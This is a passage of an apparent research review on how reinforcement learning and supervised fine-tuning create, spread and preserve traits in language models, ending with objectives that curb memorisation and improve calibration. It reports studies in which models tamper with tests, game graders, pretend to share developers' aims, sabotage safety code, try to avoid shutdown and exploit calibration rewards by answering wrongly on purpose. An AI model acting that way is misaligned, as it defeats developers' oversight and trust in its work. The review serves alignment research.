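The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the belief that changed its behaviour was the one about honesty. This would be expected if the checkpoint already assumed that graders reward finished tasks. In a second exercise, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, the gap was also small early in the run and large later.

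This is the best available evidence that reinforcement learning creates a disposition, because both checkpoints trained on the same documents with the same loss. The documents supplied a belief about the grader, and that belief mattered more in the checkpoint with more earlier reinforcement learning. However, this is not a matched comparison of objectives. Nobody trained a copy of the early checkpoint by SFT on the responses that the later reinforcement learning produced, so the effect could come from those responses rather than from the reward.

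Models that had learned to hack gave a similar result. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had used verifiable rewards to train two open models on coding tasks whose tests they could tamper with. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap on list comprehensions was 33 points in the original model and 86 in the trained one. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned to hack less thoroughly. The documents never mentioned the exploits the models had learned, so training on particular hacks had strengthened something broader.

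Evidence from other companies' models is less direct because it concerns awareness of graders, which a model can have without trying to please them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that a monitor of internal activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, and that unspoken reasoning about graders increased during the training of Claude Fable 5.

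### A failure to replicate

All of the o3 evidence comes from one run of one family of models. In December 2026, vigji repeated the test on Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

Olmo 3 is a much smaller project than o3 and probably went through far less reinforcement learning, so both results could be right. A null result is also hard to interpret with this method. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a model may show no gap because it failed to recall what it read. Until someone measures a second large run, we can't rule out that o3's growing gap was specific to how OpenAI trained it.

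### Turner's objection

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against expecting models trained with reinforcement learning to seek reward by default. The training algorithm uses reward, a number, to strengthen the computations that led to it. In the policy gradient, reward only sets the size and direction of a change to the network, and the network can change without representing the reward.

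In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when they moved it. It had earned full reward throughout training, yet it pursued neither the reward nor the coin. Turner also points out that training can't reinforce interfering with the reward signal if the agent has never done it. An agent that understood the consequences might avoid interfering, as a person might avoid an addictive drug.

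High reward does not prove that a model is seeking reward, but training may still strengthen reasoning about the grader. This is more likely in language models than in game-playing agents, because language models are pretrained on text full of exams, markers, unit tests and explanations of reinforcement learning. They can learn to reason about graders from this text, and reward can then reinforce that reasoning.

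### Which traits a reward strengthens

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, express this kind of selection with an equation that George Price derived for evolution in 1970. Let $s$ be how strongly a response shows some trait, and let $\omega$ be the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait then changes by

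$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s),$$

provided that each response keeps the same score for the trait. A trait spreads if the responses that show it gain probability, whether or not it helped to earn the reward. If one puts $\omega = e^{r/\beta}/Z$, which takes the model straight to the optimum of KL-penalized training, the equation becomes the formula that Shapira and colleagues used for sycophancy.

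Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 2% of its attempts and succeeds in 80% of those, but in only 40% of the rest. If a round of training reweights attempts in proportion to their reward, the share that involves such reasoning rises to 3.9%. If neither success rate changes, the odds double each round, so most attempts would involve such reasoning after six rounds.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They trained the model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which each prompt mentioned an answer suggested by another person, and rewarded only correct answers. The share of suggestions that were correct varied from 10% to 90% between runs. Across these runs, the equation closely tracked how much training increased or decreased the influence of wrong suggestions on the model.

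The equation also shows that a reward cannot spread a trait that no response shows, because the covariance is then zero. If one response in a billion shows the trait, a million samples have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it. Pretraining and SFT therefore influence which hacks reinforcement learning can find. The post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, discusses this point as "rich-get-richer dynamics".

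### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

In the example above, the other attempts never improved. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical toy model, lets them. It divides a model's attempts into those that reason about reward and those that use skills specific to the task. At its core is something like the replicator equation from evolutionary biology,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \propto p(1-p)(s_R - s_L),$$

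where $p$ is the share of attempts that reason about reward, and $s_R$ and $s_L$ are the success rates with and without such reasoning. Both success rates can climb to 100%, and each improves faster the more attempts rely on it.

With a single training environment, the outcome depends on where the two skills start and how fast each improves. If the task-specific skill catches up early, the difference $s_R - s_L$ vanishes and $p$ stops rising while it is still small. Reward-seeking becomes dominant if it starts ahead and the task-specific skill is slow to catch up, or if it improves fast enough to get ahead early.

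More environments can change the outcome because learning in one carries over to the others. Suppose reasoning about graders carries over at a rate of 10%, since graders have much in common, while a task-specific trick carries over at 0.1%. With 100 environments, each one benefits from 10.9 times as much learning about graders as it would alone, but only 1.1 times as much learning of its own trick. In the model, training with enough environments can produce a reward-seeker even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start. The number of environments required follows roughly a power law.

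No experiment has yet measured these rates of transfer in a real training run, and the essay warns against taking the details seriously. It assumes, for instance, that getting better at a task does not improve attempts that reason about reward. A reader raised the more basic objection that arithmetic also transfers between tasks. Varied training should favour any general skill, including those developers want, and reward-seeking gains only if it offers something those skills do not.

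Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns such arguments into measurable quantities. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes how much each training pressure contributes to a trait's rise or fall. The researchers verified it in experiments across reinforcement-learning pipelines.

When an agent runs to the right instead of collecting the coin, developers can move the coin around during training. If varied training favours reward-seeking, as the toy model suggests, this standard remedy also favours it. Moving the coin does not correct a reward-seeker, because satisfying the grader earns the reward wherever the coin is.

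### Learning to hack from text

Supervised fine-tuning can also produce these habits. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about a thousand examples in which an assistant games the stated scoring method on small, harmless tasks such as writing a poem or a simple function. Models fine-tuned on these examples went on to game other scoring methods. They also preferred less knowledgeable graders and, when asked to write their own reward function, wrote one that was easy to maximize. Those last two behaviours look more like reward-seeking than copied tricks, even though the training used no reward. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 also misbehaved in unrelated ways, such as giving users harmful advice and trying to avoid being shut down.

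Models can learn to reward hack without seeing examples of it. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained models on synthetic documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to reward hack but contained no demonstrations. These models hacked more than models trained on documents that denied the tendency. Ordinary post-training then removed the most serious behaviour.

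The experiments on gpt-oss-120b allow a rough comparison of the two routes. To make their grader-pleasing model, Højmark and colleagues instructed the original model to act for the grader and kept the transcripts in which it did. They then removed the instruction, rewrote the reasoning so that pleasing the grader appeared as the model's own aim, and fine-tuned on the edited transcripts. The table gives the gap on list comprehensions when the grader's preference conflicts with that of users.

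| Version of gpt-oss-120b | Further training | Gap in the grader's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 29 points |
| Reward hacker | Reinforcement learning on tasks with flawed tests | 83 points |
| Grader-pleaser | SFT on selected and rewritten transcripts | 81 points |

On this measure, a small amount of supervised data had as much effect as reinforcement learning, so a reward is not necessary to produce reward-seeking. But that data had to be designed for the purpose, whereas Redwood only rewarded solutions that passed the tests, and the tendency emerged as a by-product. The two models may also differ in ways the measure misses, since Højmark and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning created surface patterns rather than deep preferences.

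*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* compared exploits learned through reinforcement learning with the same exploits learned by imitation. It trained models with reinforcement learning in four environments with built-in loopholes. For example, a model could comply only when it seemed to be under test, or overstate its confidence in its answers. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes, while their scores on the actual task sometimes stayed level or improved. Supervised fine-tuning on an exploiting model's output passed the habit to other models. In several cases, though not all, the habit was more persistent when a model had learned it through reinforcement learning. If this holds more widely, behaviour learned from a reward would be harder to remove than the same behaviour learned by imitation.

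### From hacking to wider misbehaviour

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) combined both routes. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, started with a pretrained model and gave it general knowledge of reward hacking through synthetic documents or a prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments they knew to be exploitable, taken from Anthropic's own training.

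Other kinds of misbehaviour rose sharply in tests at about the point in training when the model learned to hack. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious requests and, in one test, tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. Nothing in the training had rewarded any of this. The timing suggests that the model had to practise hacks, not just know about them, for the misbehaviour to emerge. Later RLHF on chat conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a partial version of the effect outside a company's training environments.

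MacDiarmid and colleagues largely prevented reward hacking from spreading to other misbehaviour by changing the prompt used during training. When they told the model that hacking was acceptable in this setting, it still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

The reward and the environments were the same with either prompt, so the reward explains the hacking but not how far the misbehaviour spread. The spread depended on what hacking meant in context, much as training on insecure code leads to wider misalignment only when nobody has asked for insecure code. On the persona selection model, cheating is evidence of a bad character when it violates instructions but not when it is permitted. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests another reason why inoculation might help. If the prompt permits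 whatever behaviour is rewarded, a model that simply follows instructions can get nearly as much reward as one that seeks it, so training is less likely to favour the reward-seeker.

Inoculation leaves the hacking itself in place, and it may only hide the wider misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which Højmark and colleagues cite, found that after common remedies of this kind, the misbehaviour can return when a prompt contains the right cue.

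## Whether traits survive later training

A trait produced by one training objective can seem to disappear during later training and still return, as some misbehaviour does when a prompt contains the right cue. A trait can therefore survive in three senses. It is *visible* if the finished model shows it in ordinary use. It is *recoverable* if ordinary tests find no sign of it, but a little further training brings it back faster than the same training would produce it in a model that never had it. It is *detectable* if researchers can find signs of it in the network's activations even though the model's behaviour looks normal.

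A test of whether a trait survived later training needs a comparison with a model that never had the trait, because some traits are easy to teach to any model. Text that a chatbot has memorized but refuses to recite is a borderline case, because a clever prompt can recover it without retraining.

### The pull of pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that fine-tuned behaviour tends to revert toward what the model learned in pretraining, because pretraining uses so much more data. The paper treats a language model as a program for compressing text. An efficient code uses one bit for a token with probability 1/2 and three bits for one with probability 1/8, so the next-token loss measures the length of the compressed text. A model with limited capacity compressing several datasets together saves the most space by fitting the largest one well, here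 the pretraining data.

Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller alignment data and $D_3$ a still smaller set of new data. $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how poorly the model compresses the first two, and $l$ is the size of $D_3$ relative to $D_2$. Under an assumption about how probability is distributed within each dataset, Ji and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}.$$

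Up to a constant factor, new data damages the model's fit to the alignment data $k$ times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, where $k$ is the size of the pretraining set divided by the size of the alignment set (for example, 10,000). Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same force.

The theorem describes a model fitted to all the data at once, while developers train on the datasets in turn. Where the two datasets conflict, a model fitted to both at once would give the alignment data about one ten-thousandth of the weight, so alignment training would hardly change its answers. Real fine-tuning changes them a lot, because recent data has more influence than its share of the total. The theorem may correctly predict which behaviour changes first, but $k$ is not a reliable estimate of how fast it changes.

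In their first experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on a dataset split into three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after each part. They then trained later checkpoints on responses from earlier ones (going back) and earlier checkpoints on responses from later ones (going forward). Going back produced a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. Between the first and last checkpoints of Llama 2 7B, the loss on general instructions was 0.167 going back and 0.235 going forward. On safety data the losses were nearly equal, at 0.285 and 0.288. The two directions used different texts, so part of the gap may exist only because the earlier checkpoints' responses were easier to predict.

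In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (safe answers, or favourable film reviews) and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples started out better but ended up worse after the negative examples. Scores fell quickly at first and then levelled off. The drop was steeper in larger models (within a range of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (within a range of 2 to 3 trillion tokens). The scores could have levelled off because the models had learned the negative examples, which trained directly against the positive behaviour, but that doesn't explain why more positive training led to a worse final score.

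If Ji and colleagues are right, the effects of pretraining should outlast those of post-training, and more so in larger models. Byrnes expects instead that enough reinforcement learning will dilute what a model learned by imitation. The experiments cannot be used to settle the disagreement, because every stage used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

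In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning, using GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Both methods used the same prompts for each task. They repeated the training with dozens of settings and compared the methods at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

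The amount of forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point $\pi_0$, measured on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\right].$$

Shenfeld and colleagues built a small image-recognition problem to study this. In that problem, a curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method they used. In the language models, it explained 71%. Changes in the network's weights predicted forgetting much less well, explaining 34% to 58% of the variation in the small problem.

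Reinforcement learning moves a model less because it learns from answers the model already gives. If $p$ is the model's current distribution and $R$ is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, discarding the wrong answers leaves the distribution

$$q = \arg\min_{q'} \mathrm{KL}(q' \,\|\, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{q'}[R] = 1,$$

which is the closest one to $p$ that is always right. Dymetman's filtered model is an example. SFT on an answer key that lists only one of the right answers aims instead for a model that always gives that answer, which is just as accurate but further from the starting point.

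Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the closest solution the model can represent, under conditions that neural networks do not strictly meet. Some of Dymetman's runs collapsed onto a single answer, which shows that training can miss that solution even in a tiny problem. The proof also concerns the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, but this gap is minor because that version predicted forgetting nearly as well in the small problem, at 93%.

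Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers and makes wrong answers less likely. To find out which difference matters, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the science questions with four methods.

| Method | Answers used for training | Pushes wrong answers down? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model's own | Yes | Low |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model's own, right ones only | No | Low |
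| SFT | From a fixed dataset | No | High |
| SimPO, a preference method | From a fixed dataset | Yes | High |

How much a model forgot depended on the source of the answers it was trained on. Song Lai and colleagues (2025) had attributed the reduced forgetting to learning from wrong answers, but models trained with 1–0 Reinforce, which ignores wrong answers, also forgot little.

Two further controls separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. In the small problem, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would move the network least, and the network forgot less after SFT on those labels than after reinforcement learning. SFT on the output of a model trained by reinforcement learning achieved the same trade-off as reinforcement learning itself. The ordinary SFT loss therefore protects old skills just as well when the data is suitable. Reinforcement learning generates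 such data automatically, but a developer who uses SFT has to produce it.

### What a gentler update preserves

Shenfeld and colleagues measured skills rather than safety traits, but the mechanism doesn't depend on whether a trait is good or bad. Reinforcement learning on mathematics should therefore tend to preserve a model's honesty, along with any flattery it learned during SFT. Consistent with this, OLMo 3's final reinforcement learning stage barely changed how often the model abandoned correct answers when challenged.

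One trait can change a lot even when the model changes little overall. The same stage markedly raised OLMo 3's agreement with users' stated opinions, and o3's tendency to follow its grader grew during reinforcement learning. The solution closest to the starting model must still earn the reward, so a trait that helps earn it can grow a great deal. A small update leaves in place the traits that don't affect the reward.

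*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a June 2026 post from Google DeepMind, describes a similar pattern in a commercial model. Most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pretraining and SFT together, rather than from stages such as reinforcement learning. The researchers do not claim this holds for other companies' models, and they note that it may change in later versions of Gemini. The finding could be because reinforcement learning changes unrelated traits very little, or because Gemini's rewards happened to have little to do with those properties.

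### Goals left over from an earlier stage

Training a language model through a hundred different pipelines would be very expensive. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained small agents in mazes this way instead. Each agent learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most then learned to reach a second object in another training stage of equal length. In their main analysis, they tested 108 agents in 276 kinds of maze, each containing a pair of objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

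The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would favour in about 90% of clear-cut cases. The choices also reflected all of an agent's training. An agent that learned to seek a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new feature.

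A simple model accounts for both effects. Brown and Young assume that an agent values an object according to its features, and that each stage raises those values until the current goal is worth a fixed amount:

$$w = w_0 + \frac{\tau^{-1} - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi \rVert^2}\, S^{\top}\phi.$$

Here $w_0$ and $w$ are the agent's values before and after the stage, $\phi$ lists the goal's features, $S$ describes how easily the agent learns each feature, and $\tau^{-1}$ is the fixed amount. Suppose the fixed amount is 2, all values start at zero, and the agent learns every feature equally easily.

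| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the red cross is already worth 1 when training on it begins, because it is red. The agent needs to learn only one more unit of value, which it splits between red and cross. After this stage, it would choose a blue diamond over a blue cross, even though its latest training rewarded reaching a cross.

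With fitted values for $S$ and $\tau$, the model predicted which object an agent would favour in 87.7% of clear-cut cases, across a larger set of 298 agents. Accuracy was 87.1% when the model left out the order of the stages, and 77.3% when it used only the last stage. Earlier training therefore had a considerable effect on which object an agent favoured, but the order of the stages made little difference. This gives some support to treating all the training data as one pool, as Ji and colleagues do, although they consider datasets of vastly different sizes.

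These results show that early goals can persist, but not that they usually do in language models. The agents had no pretraining, Brown and Young trained each one only once, and every stage used the same reinforcement learning algorithm. In the main experiment, the second stage also didn't discourage the agents from pursuing their first goal, because the old object never appeared.

### Erasure by unrelated training

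In language models, even training that never mentions a trait can erase it. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to respond in line with a philosophy of impermanence. This training was meant to make the model less likely to act in its own interest, for instance by copying itself out of a company's systems. One version had only SFT on example responses. The other had "midtraining", meaning next-token training on synthetic documents, before the same kind of SFT.

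De la Fuente and Conmy gave both versions further SFT on harmless general prompts, with answers in Qwen's own style. Self-interested misbehaviour rose again. At the worst point, the version with SFT alone had lost 88% of its improvement over the original model, and the version with midtraining had lost 39%. Each figure comes from one run. Ji and colleagues would predict this kind of reversion, but training on answers in Qwen's own style also pulls the model back toward its original behaviour.

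Both versions learned the trait through the next-token loss, so the large difference in how well it survived came from the data and the extra stage of training. Mixing some of Qwen's own answers into the original SFT also helped the behaviour survive. De la Fuente and Conmy have not tested whether it would survive reinforcement learning.

Whether later training erases a trait also depends on the trait. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to misbehave and then trained them to be more consistent. Two of the consistency methods reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs. Sycophancy fell in only 12–42% of runs, depending on the method, and mostly got worse in the rest. A developer who checked only for reward hacking could wrongly conclude that the extra training had corrected the model's misbehavior.

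### Removal by objective

The most needed experiment would teach a model the same trait by SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, then try to remove it from each version in the same way. Few studies have done this. *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), comes closest but does not include reinforcement learning. They made chat models unsafe with four variants of SFT and two preference methods, DPO and ORPO (which adds a preference term to the SFT loss). They then used all six methods to make two of the models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, safe again.

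Retraining with DPO generally restored the most safety to Llama 3.1, though it somewhat reduced the model's general ability and worked less well when certain variants of SFT had made the model unsafe. The other methods reduced unsafe answers by similar amounts whether ORPO or most of the SFT variants had caused them. This suggests that the objective that produced a trait only modestly affects how easily developers can remove it. But these other methods sometimes worsened unsafe behaviour that DPO had caused. One of the two safety datasets used for retraining also worked clearly better than the other.

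Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 to be unsafe and then safe again five times in a row. Neither kind of training fully erased the effects of the other. Each harmful round left the model less unsafe than the previous harmful round had, and each repair left it less safe than the previous repair had.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* offers the best available clue for reinforcement learning. In its study of exploits, habits learned from reward were harder to remove than imitated ones in several cases, though not all. Theory gives no clear prediction. Reinforcement learning changes a model less, so later training might have less to undo. But a trait built from the model's own responses might be more closely tied to the rest of its behaviour, so that removing it would also damage useful skills. Shenfeld and colleagues do not settle this, because they measured how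 much reinforcement learning erases, not how well its effects survive the next stage.

### Traces inside the network

A model can behave normally after retraining even if its network has not returned to its earlier state. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Retraining on correct data reduced the activity of the internal features that contributed most to the misalignment. However, when the retraining data was about health instead of code, a feature linked to a "toxic persona" became less active but stayed above its original level.

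The remaining activity might be too weak to affect any answer, or it might make the misalignment easier to bring back. To find out which, researchers would have to retrain the model lightly toward the old behaviour and see whether it learned that behaviour sooner than a model that never had it.

The traces a trait leaves in a model also depend on how the model acquired it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning on a narrow subject biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can identify the subject. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues) reports that the training method strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret models with deliberately implanted traits. A trait that is easy to find after SFT on a few thousand examples might therefore be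 much harder to find if it emerged gradually during reinforcement learning.

A full experiment would need to test all three senses of "lasting". Researchers would first train the trait to equal strength with each objective, rather than for an equal number of steps, because misalignment appeared in far fewer steps with SFT than with reinforcement learning in the persona-features study. They would then give every version the same unrelated training, measure how often the trait still appeared and how quickly it returned, and check for traces in the activations. They would also train another version with SFT on the responses recorded during the reinforcement learning run, to separate the effect of the loss from that of the responses.

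## Changing the objective compared with changing the data

Developers often change their training objectives to make models more capable. Many have dropped the KL penalty from reinforcement learning, for example. Far fewer report changing an objective to make a model safer, although researchers have tested several ways to do so. Whether developers are overlooking a useful method depends partly on whether better data would improve safety as much with less effort.

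### Skipping tokens to prevent copying

The goldfish loss is a small change to next-token training. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, left one token in every $k$, on average, out of the loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_i G_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $G_i$ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens that count. The model still reads the skipped tokens and uses them to predict what follows, but it never trains to produce them. If it later starts to recite the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess usually takes it away from the original.

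Training has to skip the same tokens every time a passage appears, because choosing at random each time would eventually train the model on all of them. Hans and colleagues therefore hash the preceding few tokens, which gives a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. Training skips the next token if that number is low enough.

They illustrate the effect with a model that has memorized a 256-token passage and gives each token a probability of 99.9%. It would recite the whole passage 77% of the time. If training had skipped a third of the tokens, and the model gave each of those a probability of 95%, it would do so only 1% of the time. If training skipped one token in 50, the same calculation gives 60%, or 2% if the model gives the skipped tokens a probability of 50%. A version of the loss that skips few tokens should therefore protect surprising text much better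 than predictable text.

In an extreme test, Hans and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model could recite 84 of the articles after training with the ordinary loss, but none when the loss skipped a quarter of the tokens. In a more realistic test, 2,000 Wikipedia passages appeared 50 times each among 20 billion tokens of training text. Skipping a quarter or a third of the tokens reduced copying to close to that of a model that had never trained on those passages.

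The drawback of leaving tokens out of the loss is that a model learns from fewer predictions per page. If a quarter of the tokens are skipped, the model needs 26.7 billion tokens of text to get 20 billion predictions, after which it predicts new text about as well as an ordinary model. Skipping tokens also does little to hide which documents a model trained on. One attack still identified more than 60% of the training articles at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

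Later tests used larger models and skipped fewer tokens. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compared the goldfish loss with the ordinary loss in models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, skipping only 2% of tokens. It measured copying with Rouge-L, which is 1 when a continuation matches the original exactly. After 128 repetitions, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4 and did about as well on general benchmarks. *Democratizing AI* (2025) applied the goldfish loss while continuing to train models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, and copying fell to roughly the level of unseen text. Copying rose slightly in the larger model, probably because that model had already memorized some of the skipped tokens in its original training, so developers who want the full benefit would need to use the loss from the start.

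*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open Swiss models, describes training 8- and 70-billion-parameter models this way on 15 trillion tokens, with 2% skipped. The developers inserted passages from old books into the training data up to 128 times, and the models' Rouge-L scores on them stayed near 0.18, the same as for books left out of the training data. Only 22 of 10,672 test passages scored 0.7 or more, all from works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, which also appear elsewhere in the training data with small differences. Even a moved line break changes the hash that determines which tokens to skip, so training skips different tokens in each version, and the model can learn the whole text from the versions combined.

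Removing duplicates from the data has a similar weakness, since near-duplicates are hard to find in web-scale data. Even so, Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that deduplication made language models emit memorized text about ten times less often and shortened training. A developer can use both deduplication and the goldfish loss, but they were tested differently, so we can't tell from these results which one prevents more copying.

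### Training on noised images

A diffusion model determines the layout of a picture at high noise levels and adds fine detail at low ones. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* proposes Ambient Diffusion, which uses this separation to limit copying. Before training, the developer adds noise to each image once and saves the noisy version. Above that noise level, the model trains only on the saved versions, with a loss adjusted so that it still learns to predict clean images. Below that level, it trains on the clean originals as usual. The model can therefore copy textures from its training images but has much less opportunity to copy whole compositions. Even a model that memorized the noisy versions perfectly could not recover the originals from them.

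The researchers compared this with ordinary training on small sets of images, choosing the noise level so that image quality was about equal. The table gives the share of generated images close enough to a training image to count as exact copies.

| Training images | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, Ambient | Faces, ordinary | Faces, Ambient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 56.6% | 9.6% | 47.9% | 29.9% |
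| 1,000 | 43.4% | 26.3% | 33.9% | 7.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.46% | 0.42% |

With 300 faces, changing the objective cut copying by more than a third. Using ten times as many faces under the ordinary objective cut it by 99% and also gave better images. Ambient Diffusion is therefore most useful where data is scarce, as in some kinds of medical imaging.

Ambient Diffusion by itself did little to reduce the copying of training images in a model that follows text prompts. In a test that fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 10,000 captioned images, it lowered the average similarity between a generated image and its nearest training image only from 0.378 to 0.373. Most of the copying came from the captions, because certain prompts led to the same training image every time. An existing method that targets this problem lowered the similarity to 0.208, and adding Ambient Diffusion lowered it to 0.192.

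### Rewards for accurate confidence

Because a reward for correctness alone encourages guessing, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence $q$ along with each answer, and used the reward

$$R = a - (q - a)^2,$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR).

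If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$, the expected reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. This is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true confidence. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty earns 0.20.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that under some other scoring rules, a model can get a higher reward by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting almost no confidence than by answering honestly. If a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an answer with an honest 60% confidence gets −0.07 on average, while a deliberate mistake gets nearly 0. A Brier score with a weight above 1 has the same flaw, and RLCR's weight is exactly 1. Tan and colleagues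 found that models exploited such rewards on realistic datasets, so trying to improve calibration can itself cause reward hacking.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on questions that require combining facts from several passages, then tested it on those and on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
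|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR also prompts the model to reason about its uncertainty, but most of the improvement came from the reward. With the same prompt, the model rewarded only for correctness still had a calibration error of 0.34 on the trained task. Without reasoning about its uncertainty, the RLCR model had an error of 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long as with that reasoning.

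The classifier result in the third row weakens the case for changing the objective. The classifier is a second model that learns to predict whether the first one's answers are right, and its results came close to RLCR's without any change to the first model's training. On mathematics the two methods had the same calibration error, and the classifier was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. RLCR's main advantage there is that a developer doesn't need to run two large models. A calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still high. Work on the method continues in papers such as *RL-ARC* (2026), which also uses the confidence a model states about its reasoning.

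### Labels and documents in pretraining

Developers can also build preferences into pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Tomasz Korbak and colleagues automatically scored pieces of the training text and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each. They trained small language models to predict the text given its marker, then supplied the "good" marker when generating. This cut undesirable output, such as insults and personal details, by up to a factor of ten and largely preserved the models' abilities. It also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same preferences.

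Adding markers to the training data could count as a new objective or a new dataset, since the loss is still next-token prediction and only the markers are new. The goldfish loss is similarly ambiguous in practice, because the Apertus developers apply its mask while loading the data.

*Safety Pretraining*, a 2025 paper by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, marks harmful text with a tag, a successor to those markers. It combines the tag with filtering, rewritten versions of unsafe pages and examples of refusals. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, these measures together lowered the attack success rate from about 39% to about 8%, with no loss on general benchmarks.

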